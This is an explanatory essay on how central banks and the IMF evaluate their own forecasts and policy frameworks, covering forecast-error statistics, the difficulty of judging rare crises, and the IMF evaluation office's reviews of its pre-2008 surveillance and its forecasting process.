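# How central banks and the IMF review their own forecasts and policy frameworks, and what AI developers could take from it

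## How forecasts and policy frameworks are judged, and why rare crises make it hard

Central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) act on expectations of how economies will be doing a year or more ahead. A central bank issues a country's money and sets its short-term interest rate, mainly to keep inflation low and steady. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets rates through its Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), and the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, does so through its Monetary Policy Committee (MPC). The IMF belongs to its roughly 190 member governments. It lends to members that run short of foreign money, and it monitors their economies and the world's, a task it calls surveillance. Each April and October it publishes forecasts for nearly every country.

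Central banks and the IMF sometimes make serious errors, and the worst tend to come in crises, which are too rare for them to learn much from repeated experience. Over the past two decades, they have begun formally reviewing their own judgment, using evaluation offices, outside reviewers and scheduled reassessments of strategy. Companies that develop advanced AI systems and their regulators face a similar difficulty because they have to estimate the risk of accidents that have seldom or never happened. How far the economists' methods apply to AI depends on what those methods can establish in economics.

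A central bank needs forecasts because a change in the interest rate, its main instrument, takes a couple of years to have its full effect on inflation. The bank therefore does best to set the rate so that its inflation forecast for a couple of years ahead matches its target, as Svensson explains in *Evaluating monetary policy*, a text from Sweden's central bank. The IMF uses forecasts to warn its members and to work out how much a borrower needs. A central bank's job is to manage the risk of inflation, as Coroneo (2025) points out in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, so forecast accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well it does that job.

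A forecast is a claim about the future, for instance that inflation will be 2.4% in two years. A decision is a choice that rests partly on such claims, such as raising the interest rate by a quarter of a point. A policy framework is a central bank's published statement of its goals and how it will pursue them, for example a 2% inflation target and a plan for what to do after inflation has run below it.

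Any of these can fail while the others succeed. As Svensson notes, inflation can land on target after mistaken rate decisions, because a lucky shock can cancel an error. Inflation can also miss the target after a sound decision if something unforeseeable happens during the two years the decision takes to work. Frameworks are the hardest to judge. A committee sets rates about every six weeks but keeps a framework for years, and the framework may face only one serious test in that time, or none.

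### Error, bias and efficiency

The arithmetic of forecast evaluation starts with the forecast error:

error = outcome − forecast

A positive error means that the forecast was too low. For N forecasts with errors e₁ to e_N, evaluators calculate two summary figures:

bias = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) / N

RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_N²) / N]

Forecasts are biased if they are too high or too low on average. The root mean squared error (RMSE) measures the size of a typical miss. Because it squares the errors, one miss of four points counts as much as sixteen misses of one point. A forecast is efficient if no information available to the forecaster at the time could have predicted its error.

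An invented forecaster with four years of inflation forecasts shows how the measures come apart:

| Year | Forecast (%) | Outcome (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | −1 |

The errors cancel, so the bias is zero. The RMSE is √(2/4), or about 0.71 points. But the forecasts are inefficient, because the lowest was too low and the highest was too high. Anyone who knew of this pattern could have improved the forecasts by moving each one toward the middle.

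The standard test for this is a regression of outcomes on forecasts, which the economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed in 1969:

outcome = a + b × forecast + residual

The benchmark is a = 0 and b = 1, which means the forecasts need no correction. If b is 1 and a is not zero, the forecasts are off by a constant amount. If b is below 1, the forecaster predicts swings that are too large, and if b is above 1, swings that are too small. For the four years in the table, the best-fitting line has a = 1.5 and b = 0.4. Replacing each forecast with 1.5 + 0.4 × forecast would have cut the RMSE from 0.71 to 0.22, but this overstates the benefit because the line was fitted to the same four outcomes. Evaluators check whether a and b together differ from the benchmark by more than chance would explain, which requires far more than four observations.

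Bank of England staff run this regression along with several related tests. Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from forecast errors*, distinguish weak efficiency, where the forecaster's own past forecasts could not have improved the present one, from strong efficiency, where nothing known at the time could have. A common test of weak efficiency checks whether revisions to the forecast for a given date are predictable. They should not be if the forecaster absorbs news fully, because each revision then reflects only new information. If a cut this quarter makes another cut next quarter likely, the forecaster is responding to bad news too slowly. Nobody can test strong efficiency completely, because nobody can list everything a forecaster might have known. The Bank's staff instead test pairs of variables, checking for example whether growth forecasts predict errors in inflation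 forecasts.

Volatile years produce large errors for everyone, so evaluators also compare an institution's forecasts with others exposed to the same shocks. These may come from private forecasters or from a mechanical rule, such as assuming that inflation will stay where it is. Coroneo notes that such naive rules are often hard to beat consistently.

Whether a biased forecast is a bad one also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The RMSE gives overestimates and underestimates of the same size equal weight. A central bank that fears underestimating inflation may reasonably forecast on the high side, and its forecasts would then fail the usual tests for bias. Coroneo therefore also scores forecasts with a lopsided penalty, exp(αe) − αe − 1, where e is the outcome minus the forecast. With α = 0.5, a two-point underestimate gets about twice the penalty of a two-point overestimate.

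### Where a miss comes from

Most central bank forecasts are conditional, meaning they hold only if certain inputs follow an assumed path, called the conditioning path. The Bank of England assumes that its own interest rate will follow financial markets' expectations, that wholesale oil and gas prices will follow forward prices, and that the government will carry out its announced tax and spending plans. Committee members need not believe all of these assumptions. Central banks often prefer a market path for the interest rate because the public might take their own forecast of it as a promise. But market paths have been poor predictors. Coroneo shows that in 2010 and 2011 investors expected a rise in UK rates that did not come. A conditional forecast can therefore be wrong even when the reasoning from inputs to result was sound.

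Evaluators can isolate part of the trouble by running the old forecast again with the inputs that actually occurred. If F(assumed) is the original forecast and F(actual) is the rerun, then

outcome − F(assumed) = [F(actual) − F(assumed)] + [outcome − F(actual)]

The difference between the two runs is the part of the error that came from the inputs. The remaining gap between the rerun and the outcome comes from everything else, including a faulty model, poor judgment and shocks not covered by the inputs. Abiry and colleagues did this for the Bank's August 2021 inflation forecast and traced 5.7 of the 8.2 percentage points of error at its peak to the inputs, especially energy prices. The split depends on the accuracy of the model that produces the rerun. If that model misjudges how energy prices affect wages, the split will attribute some of the error to the wrong source.

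The effect of judgment is harder to isolate. Published forecasts seldom come straight out of a model, because staff and committee members adjust them for events that the data do not yet reflect or for known weaknesses in the model. Unless they record each adjustment and the reason for it at the time, nobody can tell later whether the adjustments helped. Bank of England staff now intend to keep such records more systematically.

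Statistical offices revise gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy, for years after they first publish it, so a forecast can look right against the first figure and wrong against a later one. Abiry and colleagues compare forecasts with the figure available three years after the first release. By that measure, the Bank's estimates of growth in the current quarter missed by more than a percentage point in several periods, notably after the global financial crisis. Measured against the first releases, they missed by that much only in the Covid period. A reviewer then has to decide whether the forecasters should have done better with the data they had or whether the errors came from the data.

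### Why scoring fails for rare events

All of these tests need a long run of forecast errors. Samples are thin even for inflation, which the Bank of England forecasts every quarter, and far thinner for crises, which are rare. Coroneo divides ten years of inflation forecasts into halves of 20 observations each. To avoid false findings in samples that small, she raises the threshold for a significant difference from the usual 1.96 to 2.57.

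Suppose one forecaster puts the annual risk of a financial crisis at 4%, another puts it at 8%, and twenty calm years follow. The probability of twenty calm years is 0.96²⁰, or about 0.44, if the risk is 4%, and 0.92²⁰, or about 0.19, if it is 8%. The evidence favours the 4% forecast by about 2.3 to 1, so someone who began undecided between the two should now be only about 70% confident in it. Each further calm year multiplies the odds by 0.96/0.92, or about 1.04, so it takes about 70 calm years in total to reach odds of 20 to 1. A single crisis doubles the odds in favour of the 8% forecast, which cancels the evidence from about sixteen calm years. The calculation also assumes that the true risk stays constant, which makes the forecasts easier to judge than they would be in practice.

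The disagreement can still matter a great deal for policy. If a precaution costs 1 unit a year and would save 20 units in a crisis, it is worth having whenever the yearly risk of a crisis exceeds 5%. The 8% forecaster would therefore recommend it and the 4% forecaster would not, yet a working lifetime of data may not show which of them was right.

Calm years also make complacent forecasters look better. A forecaster who puts the risk at zero gains on the other two with each year that passes without a crisis. Twenty such years in a row are about five times as likely if the risk is zero as if it is 8% a year, yet a single crisis would prove the zero forecast wrong.

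Warnings are also hard to judge because people act on them, so a successful warning can look the same in the record as a false alarm. If a central bank believes a warning and cuts interest rates in time, the recession may not arrive and the warning will look false. Econlib's *Lessons from a non recession* (2024) argues that if anyone found an infallible sign of recession, the Federal Reserve would respond to it and prevent the recession, so the sign would no longer be infallible. This assumes that the Fed can respond fast enough and that interest rates can offset the shock, but the difficulty in judging warnings remains even if that is only sometimes true.

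### The record on recessions

Recessions are much more common than financial crises, and forecasters' record on them gives the best evidence on turning points. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, gathered forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They counted a recession whenever output fell over a calendar year, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases (12%). They compared the IMF's forecasts with the Consensus Forecasts, an average of private forecasters' figures.

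| Date of forecast | Recessions missed, private | Recessions missed, IMF | False alarms, private | False alarms, IMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 147 | 8 | 14 |
| October of the year before | 139 | 136 | 18 | 11 |
| April of the same year | 69 | 72 | 27 | 24 |
| October of the same year | 35 | 40 | 33 | 27 |

In April of the year before, private forecasters predicted 5 of the 153 recessions. Their growth forecasts for the recession years averaged about 3%, which was nearly six percentage points too high. A simple count of correct calls hides this because recessions were rare. The forecasters classified 1,150 of the 1,306 cases correctly, slightly fewer than the 1,153 they would have got right by never predicting a recession.

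The sample is large, with 153 recessions across 63 countries, but it contains fewer independent cases than that because recessions often hit many countries at once. Forty of the 153 occurred in 2009.

An and colleagues offer three possible explanations without claiming to settle the matter. Forecasters may lack the information or models to see a recession coming. They may lack the incentive to predict one, if a wrong prediction hurts their reputation more than a correct one helps it. Or they may revise their earlier views too slowly. The study also found that forecasters miss strong booms. Even in December of a boom year, their forecasts were about 1.5 points too low. Fear of wrongly predicting a recession would not explain this, so An and colleagues lean somewhat toward a lack of information.

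Forecasters also seem to revise slowly. When private forecasters changed a growth forecast by one point between October and April, they tended to move it another 0.35 points in the same direction by the following October. The IMF tended to move its forecasts another 0.21 points. There was no detectable pattern of this kind within recession years. By contrast, *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Forecasts* (Aktuğ and Rezghi, 2025) finds that the IMF's forecasts for more than 150 countries overreact to news, though less so to bad news. The samples differ, and the evidence does not settle whether forecasters revise too slowly.

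Forecasters do not seem to predict recoveries much better than they predict recessions. Early in the pandemic, An and Loungani (2020) found that forecasters had shown little ability to tell which recoveries would be rapid.

In 2023 the error went the other way, as the US economy grew after forecasters had seen a high risk of recession. Respondents to the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022) put the chance of a fall in US output at between 43.5% and 49.4% for each quarter of 2023. In October 2022, Bloomberg Economics put the probability of a recession within twelve months at 100%, according to Axios's *Why everyone was so wrong about the 2023 economy* (2023).

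The survey's forecast is much harder to judge than Bloomberg's, which was plainly wrong. Its panel gives a separate probability of a fall in output for each quarter but, as the Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain, no probability of a recession. If the quarters were independent, the panel's figures would imply only an 8% chance of a year without a fall. If the quarters were linked as closely as possible, the chance would be about 51%. The published averages do not show which of these the panel assumed, so one year without a fall cannot show that the panel was badly mistaken.

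Forecasts can be judged better over longer periods. Majerovitz (2023), in *Can Economists Predict Recessions?*, examined 55 years of the survey and judged its forecasts for the next quarter fairly accurate, though with a great deal of uncertainty. Calibration is a stricter standard. If forecasts are well calibrated, about 30% of the quarters given a 30% risk of contraction turn out to be contractions. *The Calibration of Probabilistic Economic Forecasts* reports strong evidence that professional forecasts of recession fail this test. Lahiri (2006) argues in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* that passing it would not be enough. A forecaster who quoted the historical average of 12% every year would be well calibrated, but the forecasts would not help anyone tell when a contraction was more likely.

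Newer methods do better at the more modest task of recognising a recession soon after it has begun. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (2025) describes an algorithm that detected all six US recessions in its test period, on average 5.2 months before the National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates US recessions, announced them. It also raised a false alarm over the slowdown of 2023–2024. It no longer does so after retraining on data up to the end of 2025, but this doesn't show that the algorithm has improved, because it now has the same hindsight as human forecasters explaining the last crisis: its training data include the slowdown and the fact that no recession followed.

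### Judging the process

Management researchers have long studied how organisations learn from events this rare. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) suggest that an organisation can study each event in detail and from several points of view, or add to its experience by studying near misses and hypothetical events. They also describe a tension between reaching an interpretation that everyone accepts and reaching the correct one. Insiders are badly placed to resolve this tension. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, a paper on why such learning so often fails, lists wishful thinking, reliance on prior beliefs and playing to audiences among the usual responses to uncertainty.

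Reviewers have much more evidence when they judge process rather than outcomes. A twenty-year period with one crisis or none still has eighty quarterly forecasting rounds, each of which can leave a record of what staff knew and what they did with it. Reviewers can check whether staff looked at more than one model, whether they logged their adjustments, and whether anyone reviewed past errors and changed something as a result. To judge how staff used evidence, reviewers need the data available at the time, because later revisions can make a reasonable interpretation look careless.

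It matters whether anyone argued for a different view, whether the argument reached the people who decided, and what reasons they gave for rejecting it. But dissent needs particular care in a review, because after a crisis it is easy to find someone who predicted it. Unless the reviewer also looks up warnings of crises that never happened, any institution will seem to have ignored good advice.

A reviewer can assess how robust a policy was to other futures without knowing which forecast was right. For the 4% and 8% forecasters, the reviewer can ask whether the institution considered the higher figure, how badly its policy would have turned out if that figure were true, and how little it would have had to give up to protect itself.

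There is a formal version of such a check for interest rates. In a working paper, Svensson (2009) proposes judging a decision by the forecasts available when the bank made it. The reviewer takes several possible paths for the interest rate and the bank's forecasts of inflation and output for each. For each path, the reviewer then calculates the average squared gap between inflation and its target, and the average squared gap between output and its sustainable level. Suppose these averages are 1.0 and 2.0 for the path the bank chose, and 0.8 and 1.9 for a slightly higher path. Judged by the bank's own forecasts, the higher path was better on both counts, whatever happened afterwards. But the check misses anything the bank's model leaves out, so a central bank whose model contains no banking crisis could pass it in the year before one.

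## The IMF's evaluation office and the crisis of 2008 that the Fund missed

The IMF has had a permanent office that reviews its judgment, the Independent Evaluation Office, since 2001. IMF staff did not see the global financial crisis building up in the United States and Europe, and the office's best-known report, from 2011, examines what they knew in the years before the crisis and what they did with that knowledge.

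### How the office works

IMF staff write the forecasts and the reports on member countries. The managing director and a few deputies, together called management, run the staff. The Executive Board, about two dozen directors who represent the member governments, oversees management. The United States has the most votes. The evaluation office answers to the Board and is independent of management and staff.

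Under the office's terms of reference, the Board appoints its director for a single six-year term, and the director may not take a staff job at the IMF afterwards. The director therefore has little to gain from pleasing the people under review. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), evaluators may see any internal information or document, with very limited exceptions. The office has its own budget, which has not grown in real terms since 2010.

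The director chooses the topics after consulting the Board, management, staff and outsiders. *Managing Risks through Transparent Accountability* (García-Silva, Sembene and Jin, 2024), the latest of four outside evaluations of the office, describes two limits on that choice: the director must base it on criteria, and the office must not interfere with the IMF's operations, including current loan programmes. The second limit protects a borrower in crisis from a public dispute over its loan, but it also means that evaluators usually study decisions years after they were made.

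The office begins an evaluation by publishing a draft issues paper. The finished report goes to the Board with a written reply from the managing director and sometimes another from the staff. The Board discusses it, and the chair's summing-up records which recommendations the directors endorse. Management then writes a plan for implementing those recommendations. This is a weak point in the design, because the people whose work the office has criticised draft the plan for correcting it. Periodic monitoring reports track what has been done about the recommendations.

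The office recently evaluated 38 IMF loans that exceeded the normal lending limits, made under a policy dating from 2002. It judged only about a third of the programmes successful, much the same share as for ordinary loans. It also found that the IMF had not comprehensively reviewed the policy since 2004. In December 2024 the Board broadly supported all five of the office's recommendations, including regular reviews of the policy, and the managing director promised an implementation plan.

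### What the IMF told its members before 2008

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) examined the Fund's surveillance from 2004 to 2007. A team led by Ruben Lamdany and Nancy Wagner read published and confidential papers, surveyed staff, and held interviews, focus groups and workshops with staff, management, Board members, national officials and people at other institutions. They accepted a finding when independent sources agreed on it, and discarded an outlying view unless they found further support for it. Evaluators commonly do this, but it is an awkward method for studying how an institution came to disregard minority opinion.

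The team asked whether IMF staff had identified the weaknesses that made the financial system fragile, and how clearly they had told member countries about them. It did not expect the IMF to have predicted the crisis, its timing or its size.

IMF staff published two main reports on the world economy twice a year, the *World Economic Outlook* and the *Global Financial Stability Report*, which deals with banks and markets. In April 2007 the *World Economic Outlook* still forecast strong growth and said that risks had declined since the previous September. The *Global Financial Stability Report* listed many of the dangers: complacent investors, credit risk moving out of the banks, and complex securities bought with borrowed money. But it described them in general terms, gave no estimate of the possible losses, and accompanied them with assurances that the large financial institutions were sound.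 The evaluators also checked whether the IMF had been franker in private and found that it had not. At a confidential Board session in July 2007, staff raised their growth forecast.

IMF economists also visit member countries, usually every year, and write a report on each. This is called an Article IV consultation, after the treaty clause that requires it. In their reports on the United States, they worried mainly about the country's heavy borrowing from abroad, and they mainly recommended a smaller budget deficit. In 2006, an analysis by one of the IMF's own departments showed that foreign borrowing had moved closely with household saving and had little to do with the budget, but the IMF still gave little attention to policies to deal with household borrowing.

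IMF staff believed that securitisation, in which lenders bundled mortgages into securities and sold them to investors, spread the risk too widely for defaults to endanger a major bank. In 2006 they attributed the growth of "exotic mortgages" to better data and more refined financial tools. In 2007, when specialist subprime lenders were already failing, they judged the main commercial and investment banks sound and the risk to the whole system low. They first analysed subprime lending in a US report in July 2007, more than six months after the trouble had surfaced.

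The IMF also had a more thorough tool, the Financial Sector Assessment Program, in which specialists examine a country's banks and regulators. The Fund asked repeatedly between 2004 and 2007 to assess the United States under the program, but the US authorities did not agree.

Britain did undergo an assessment, and the result suggests that an American one might not have helped much. In a February 2006 follow-up, IMF staff noted that UK banks relied increasingly on wholesale funding (money borrowed from markets rather than depositors) and that subprime lending was growing, but they still ranked the banking system among the strongest in the advanced economies. Nineteen months later Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that depended on wholesale funding, suffered a run. Staff had considered how much a fall in British house prices would reduce household spending, but not how much the banks would lose.

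Iceland is the starkest case. Its banking sector grew from about 100% of GDP in 2003 to almost 1,000%. IMF staff noted the sector's size in their 2007 report but did not treat it as an urgent danger. They worried about overheating, and called the country's medium-term prospects "enviable". An internal task force on financial surveillance had just cited the IMF's work on Iceland and its 2006 report on the United States as examples of good practice. Iceland's three main banks collapsed in October 2008.

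Staff also recommended the American and British approach to countries with more cautious banks. They told Germany that its banks needed to become more profitable and innovative, and observed that Canada's conservative banks earned less than American ones. Some of the rules that staff saw as impediments later helped protect such countries. Surveillance of Switzerland was better. In May 2007 a team raised concerns about the heavy borrowing and foreign exposure of the two largest Swiss banks, but the annual report on Switzerland then played them down.

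### Why the warnings did not come through

The evaluators blamed several causes that reinforced one another. They emphasized groupthink most, the tendency of a close-knit group to settle on a shared view and stop testing it. At the IMF, the shared view was that a major financial crisis in a large advanced economy was unlikely.

The clearest evidence comes from the Vulnerability Exercise, which IMF departments had jointly used since 2001 to screen emerging markets for signs of a coming crisis. Using data up to September 2007, the exercise put every country that later asked for an IMF-supported programme in its medium or high category, though this is less impressive if the medium category was wide. The exercise did not cover advanced economies, although some senior staff and Board directors had proposed adding them as early as 2003–2004. The evaluators could not fully establish why the idea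 failed, but some senior staff told them that it would have been uncomfortable to inform the governments concerned.

The evaluators used the term "intellectual capture" for adopting the outlook of the people one is supposed to examine. The IMF largely accepted the US, UK and euro-area authorities' assessments of financial matters. Its staff assumed that national regulators had information about individual banks that the IMF lacked, and that the IMF would not have had the resources to analyse it anyway. Staff opinions on the US economy typically matched the Federal Reserve's.

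The analysis was also weak. The stress tests of the time, which estimated how banks would fare in a downturn, could not capture the dangers of the new and complicated securities. Staff also struggled to connect finance with the rest of the economy, so when they discussed falling house prices, they focused on household spending and neglected bank losses.

Departments did not share what they learned with one another. A single unit covered both Ireland and the United Kingdom, yet staff warned Ireland about property lending and did not discuss similar risks with the British. They praised a Spanish rule that made banks set aside reserves in good times against later losses, but did not suggest it to either country. In 2006 and 2007, a team of IMF financial experts outlined how a disorderly fall in the dollar could grow into a systemic crisis, but nobody followed up on the work.

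Staff were also reluctant to contradict large members. Mühleisen (2026), a former IMF official, writes in *The IMF's policy advice needs a louder voice* that the office documented this reluctance in 2011 and again in 2014. Staff tended to soften their reviews of the larger economies, and conformity helped their careers more than candour did. The 2011 report is more cautious about outright political pressure, stating only that it may have had some effect.

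These causes are hard to tell apart. The Fund could have left the advanced economies out of the Vulnerability Exercise because it was overconfident, because it deferred to foreign regulators or because it feared offending powerful governments. The remedies differ. Hiring people with more varied backgrounds might reduce groupthink, but it would do little to make economists speak up if they already see the danger and think it unwise to mention it.

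### Could a reader in 2006 have known?

The evaluators chose their examples of foresight knowing that the crisis had happened. Their best example is a speech that Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, gave at a Federal Reserve conference in August 2005. Rajan argued that financial innovation could leave countries more exposed to turmoil. He said that pay and competition were pushing fund managers to take more risk, and that low interest rates made this worse. If confidence failed, he warned, banks might stop lending to one another, and a full-blown shortage of cash could follow. He called this an unlikely but very costly event. The IMF put the speech on its website, and Rajan repeated the argument elsewhere, but neither the IMF's work programme nor its main publications changed.

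Others inside the IMF had doubts too. In spring 2005 one Board director spoke of "the calm before the storm", and most of the staff who reviewed the 2006 stability report did not accept its conclusion that innovation was making banks more resilient. Outside the IMF, the FBI had warned of an "epidemic" of mortgage fraud in 2004, and by mid-2006 magazines were putting the end of the housing bubble on their covers.

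But the most prominent warning of those years, which the IMF itself made repeatedly, was that investors might suddenly abandon the dollar, lowering its value and raising interest rates. When the crisis came, investors bought dollars for safety and interest rates fell to new lows. A government that had heeded the warning would have prepared for a dollar crisis that didn't happen. The director who spoke of a storm in 2005 may have meant a fall in the dollar.

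In 2009 IMF staff tried to test whether warning signs had been visible before the crisis. They applied a new screening method for advanced economies to data available in 2006, and it rated the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland as being at high risk of a financial crisis in 2007. The evaluators pointed out that the method's designers already knew which countries had got into trouble. Judging the method would also require knowing how often it flagged countries that then had no crisis.

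Even a good screen raises many false alarms when crises are rare. Suppose that 4% of advanced economies enter a crisis in a given year, and that a screen flags 90% of these and 10% of the others. The results for 1,000 countries observed for one year each would be:

| | Crisis follows | No crisis follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 36 | 96 | 132 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 864 | 868 |

Only 27% of the warnings would come true, which is still far above the 5% risk at which the precaution in the earlier example becomes worthwhile. But a finance minister who has heard nearly three false warnings for every true one may start to ignore them.

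IMF staff made a similar point in their *Staff Response* (2011) to the evaluation office, which had recommended that the IMF be ready to err more often on the side of stressing risks in systemically important economies. Staff answered that this could lead to routine lists of risks and more false alarms, and reduce the influence of the IMF's advice.

They also objected that groupthink was "as much a description as an explanation". The evaluators, they wrote, could have examined how far staff had considered contrary views (staff thought they arguably had) and how staff had weighed those views against the mainstream evidence. Most financial experts of every background had also missed the crisis. The few whom the evaluators credited with foresight were mostly macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities, so the episode was weak evidence for hiring a more diverse staff,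 though staff favoured doing so.

Staff also complained that the evaluators had quoted them selectively. They argued that they had mentioned many of the weaknesses in their reports on the United States and the United Kingdom, and had misjudged only how much these mattered to the whole system. The evaluators also held that the IMF had urged India to keep opening its financial markets and capital account in 2006 and 2007. Staff replied that the documents, including a 2005 report by the evaluation office itself, did not support the claim that the IMF had pressed for faster opening.

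The staff's best defence was that they lacked data. Nobody outside the banks and their regulators could see how much risk the banks had kept through off-balance-sheet vehicles, and regulators resisted sharing what they knew. Staff could not have established whether securitisation was spreading the risk or concentrating it, and the evaluators gave this too little weight. But it does not excuse staff for telling the members that securitisation had spread the risk, because without the data they had no good grounds for saying so.

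That criticism would hold even if no crisis had followed, and so would the one about Rajan. A reader in 2006 could not have known that Rajan was right, but as the IMF's chief economist he had described a specific mechanism that could bring down the banking system, and the IMF did not assign anyone to work on it. Some staff told the evaluators that colleagues had thought the danger too improbable, and others said that colleagues had resented the research department for taking the lead on finance. In either case, nobody was clearly responsible for following up on his warning.

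Management did not dispute the main finding. The managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, called it a "humbling fact" that the IMF had failed to give an early, pointed warning of a systemic crisis, according to Institutional Investor's *Financial Crisis Post Mortem*.

### Whether the IMF acts on what it is told

IMF staff broadly endorsed all five recommendations in 2011: encourage dissent, reward candour toward powerful member countries, combine financial and economic analysis, get departments to work together, and give the membership one clear message about risks. They resisted some specific proposals. For example, the evaluators wanted the capital markets department to sign off on country reports, but staff thought another layer of approval might increase the pressure to conform.

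By the time the evaluation office's report appeared, the IMF had already changed a good deal. In 2009 it had begun to screen advanced economies for vulnerabilities. It had also started an early warning exercise and made stability assessments mandatory for the most important financial centres, so a government could no longer decline one as the United States had done. Staff had reached conclusions similar to the report's in their own reviews in 2008 and 2009. The crisis probably did more to bring about the reforms than the evaluation office did. In 2012 the Board required that annual consultations also examine how a country's policies affect other countries.

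Changes in procedure are easier to confirm than changes in behaviour. The evaluators noted in 2011 that earlier reviews had identified many of the same problems and that the IMF had not fully addressed them. García-Silva and colleagues report that the three earlier outside panels, in 2006, 2013 and 2018, repeatedly raised weak implementation and follow-up of the office's recommendations. They add that cultural change at the IMF is hard to achieve and to measure.

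The latest panel, the fourth to examine the office in more than twenty years, had limited evidence on this point. It interviewed widely, but only 10–15% of the people it surveyed responded, well below the rates in earlier evaluations. It also chose not to assess whether the IMF had carried out particular recommendations from the office.

The 2024 panel wanted the office to have a formal say on whether management's implementation plans and their follow-up still match what the Board endorsed. It asked for specific, measurable commitments in the plans and a brief statement from management before the Board discusses each monitoring report. It also proposed that the office make fewer recommendations and finish full evaluations within 18 months. It wanted more early-stage evaluations, like the office's study of emergency lending during the Covid pandemic, so that the IMF could still correct its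 course.

In 2025 the IMF Independent Evaluation Office adopted its first Evaluation Policy, which takes up several of these ideas. It makes the choice of topics more structured, though the office's director still makes the final decision, and provides for earlier informal discussion with the Board, management and staff. That discussion may lead to recommendations that management is more willing to carry out, but it also gives management a chance to persuade the evaluators to soften them. The policy governs the office's own procedures, while the weakness that the outside panels kept finding lies largely in what management does after an evaluation.

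The office's evaluation of the IMF's advice on taxes, spending and government debt from 2008 to 2023, released in December 2025, shows how slow the IMF can be to act on recommendations. The Bretton Woods Project, a campaign group critical of the IMF, summarises it in *IEO's fiscal policy evaluation highlights serious flaws in IMF surveillance*. The evaluators found that staff had not consistently applied proposals from the IMF's 2021 review of surveillance. Staff had had tools since 2008 for estimating how budget cuts affect rich and poor households, but seldom used them. Advice to advanced economies generally weighed sound public finances against the need to support output, while advice to poorer countries often put deficit reduction first.

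Business Report (2025) reported that the Board backed a recommendation to spell out the trade-offs between long-term spending needs and sustainable public finances, and looked to the next review of surveillance to refine the guidance. Proposals from the 2021 review that staff had applied unevenly thus came up again in a 2025 evaluation, and the Board left part of the matter to another review in 2026.

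An older case gives some support to the same conclusion. The office's first evaluation, in 2002, dealt with countries that borrow from the IMF for years. *Memo to Silvana Tenreyro* (McIntire, 2026) points out that nine of the 15 long-term borrowers in 2012 had been on the 2002 list. This is weak evidence that the IMF ignored the evaluation, because whether a country stops borrowing repeatedly depends largely on its own policies.

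The 2026 Comprehensive Surveillance Review followed criticism from the United States, the IMF's largest shareholder, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Read Our New Backgrounder on IMF Surveillance and the Upcoming Review* (2026). The Board concluded the review on 17 September 2026, according to McIntire. Civil society groups had hoped for different changes from those the United States wanted. In the Bretton Woods Project's *The IMF's upcoming surveillance review* (2025), they called for mandatory assessments of the effects of IMF policies and mandatory consultation within each country.

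In an October 2026 statement, reported in *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent welcomed the direction of the IMF's recent policy reviews. He credited them with restoring attention to exchange rates and trade imbalances, debt in poor countries, and risk-based financial supervision. But he wanted the IMF to analyse further how other countries' exchange rates and non-market policies cause imbalances, and said it would "risk being sidelined" if it kept quiet. He was asking for the candour that the evaluators found missing in 2011, but mainly about countries other than the United States.

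IMF staff have lately been blunt about the United States as well. Mühleisen notes that in their 2026 US consultation they described tariffs as a negative shock to the economy and the country's public finances as a growing risk to global stability. In the consultation with China, they estimated that the currency might be undervalued by 12–21%. Staff were much less plain about American banks in 2006. Yet none of these recent judgments appeared in the managing director's main speech before the spring meetings or in the *World Economic Outlook*, so the gap between country reports and headline messages that the evaluators described in 2011 remained fifteen years later.

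Mühleisen suggested that the 2026 review make the country findings a required part of the main publications. Another proposal would address the lack of evidence about candour by having the IMF's risk office regularly ask staff whether their messages reach the Board and the public without being watered down. Over several years, and with a higher response rate than the 2024 panel's, such a survey could show before another crisis whether staff had become freer to criticise large members.

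## The 2014 evaluation of the IMF's forecasts

The IMF's evaluation office had criticised what IMF staff told members about financial risk before 2008. It then examined the IMF's forecasts, which evaluators can compare with outcomes every year for nearly every country. The 2014 evaluation team, led by Hans Genberg, largely approved of the short-term forecasts but was less satisfied with what staff did after a forecast had gone wrong.

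### From country desks to a world forecast

The evaluators first had to find out how the IMF made its forecasts, because nobody had written a full description. *The IMF/WEO Forecast Process* (Genberg, Martinez and Salemi, 2014) describes the steps in producing the forecasts for the *World Economic Outlook*.

A forecasting round begins in the Research Department, where modellers collect news on the main economies, commodity prices, government budgets and financial markets. They feed it into a model that at the time divided the world economy into six blocks, such as the United States and emerging Asia. A committee drawn from several departments reviews the results. The Research Department then sends the economists on every country desk a memo with the model's forecasts and common assumptions on, for example, oil prices and interest rates.

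Each desk forecasts its own country using whatever method it prefers. The regional department compares the results, checking, for example, that all its African desks assume the same growth in South Africa. The Research Department then adds up the country forecasts. Current account balances, which measure net income from trade and investment abroad, should add up to nearly zero worldwide because one country's surplus is another's deficit. If they don't, or if the desks' combined growth forecast is far from the model's, the desks have to revise or explain their figures. Management reviews the forecasts last. The Executive Board discusses them but does not approve them. This was still the case for the October 2026 edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), which directors discussed on 28 September and which represents only the staff's views.

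The whole process took about 80 days, compared with two weeks for the Federal Reserve's forecasts of foreign economies. Private forecasters told the evaluators that the IMF's figures were "stale" by the time they came out.

The forecasters use judgment at almost every step. The modellers adjust their model's results, and the desk economists rely mainly on a spreadsheet that links a country's budget, trade, banking and national income. The spreadsheet keeps the numbers consistent, but the economist still has to supply many of them, sometimes from a small model and often from experience or the government's own forecast. About three-quarters of desk economists said their predecessor's method was an important reason for their own choice of method.

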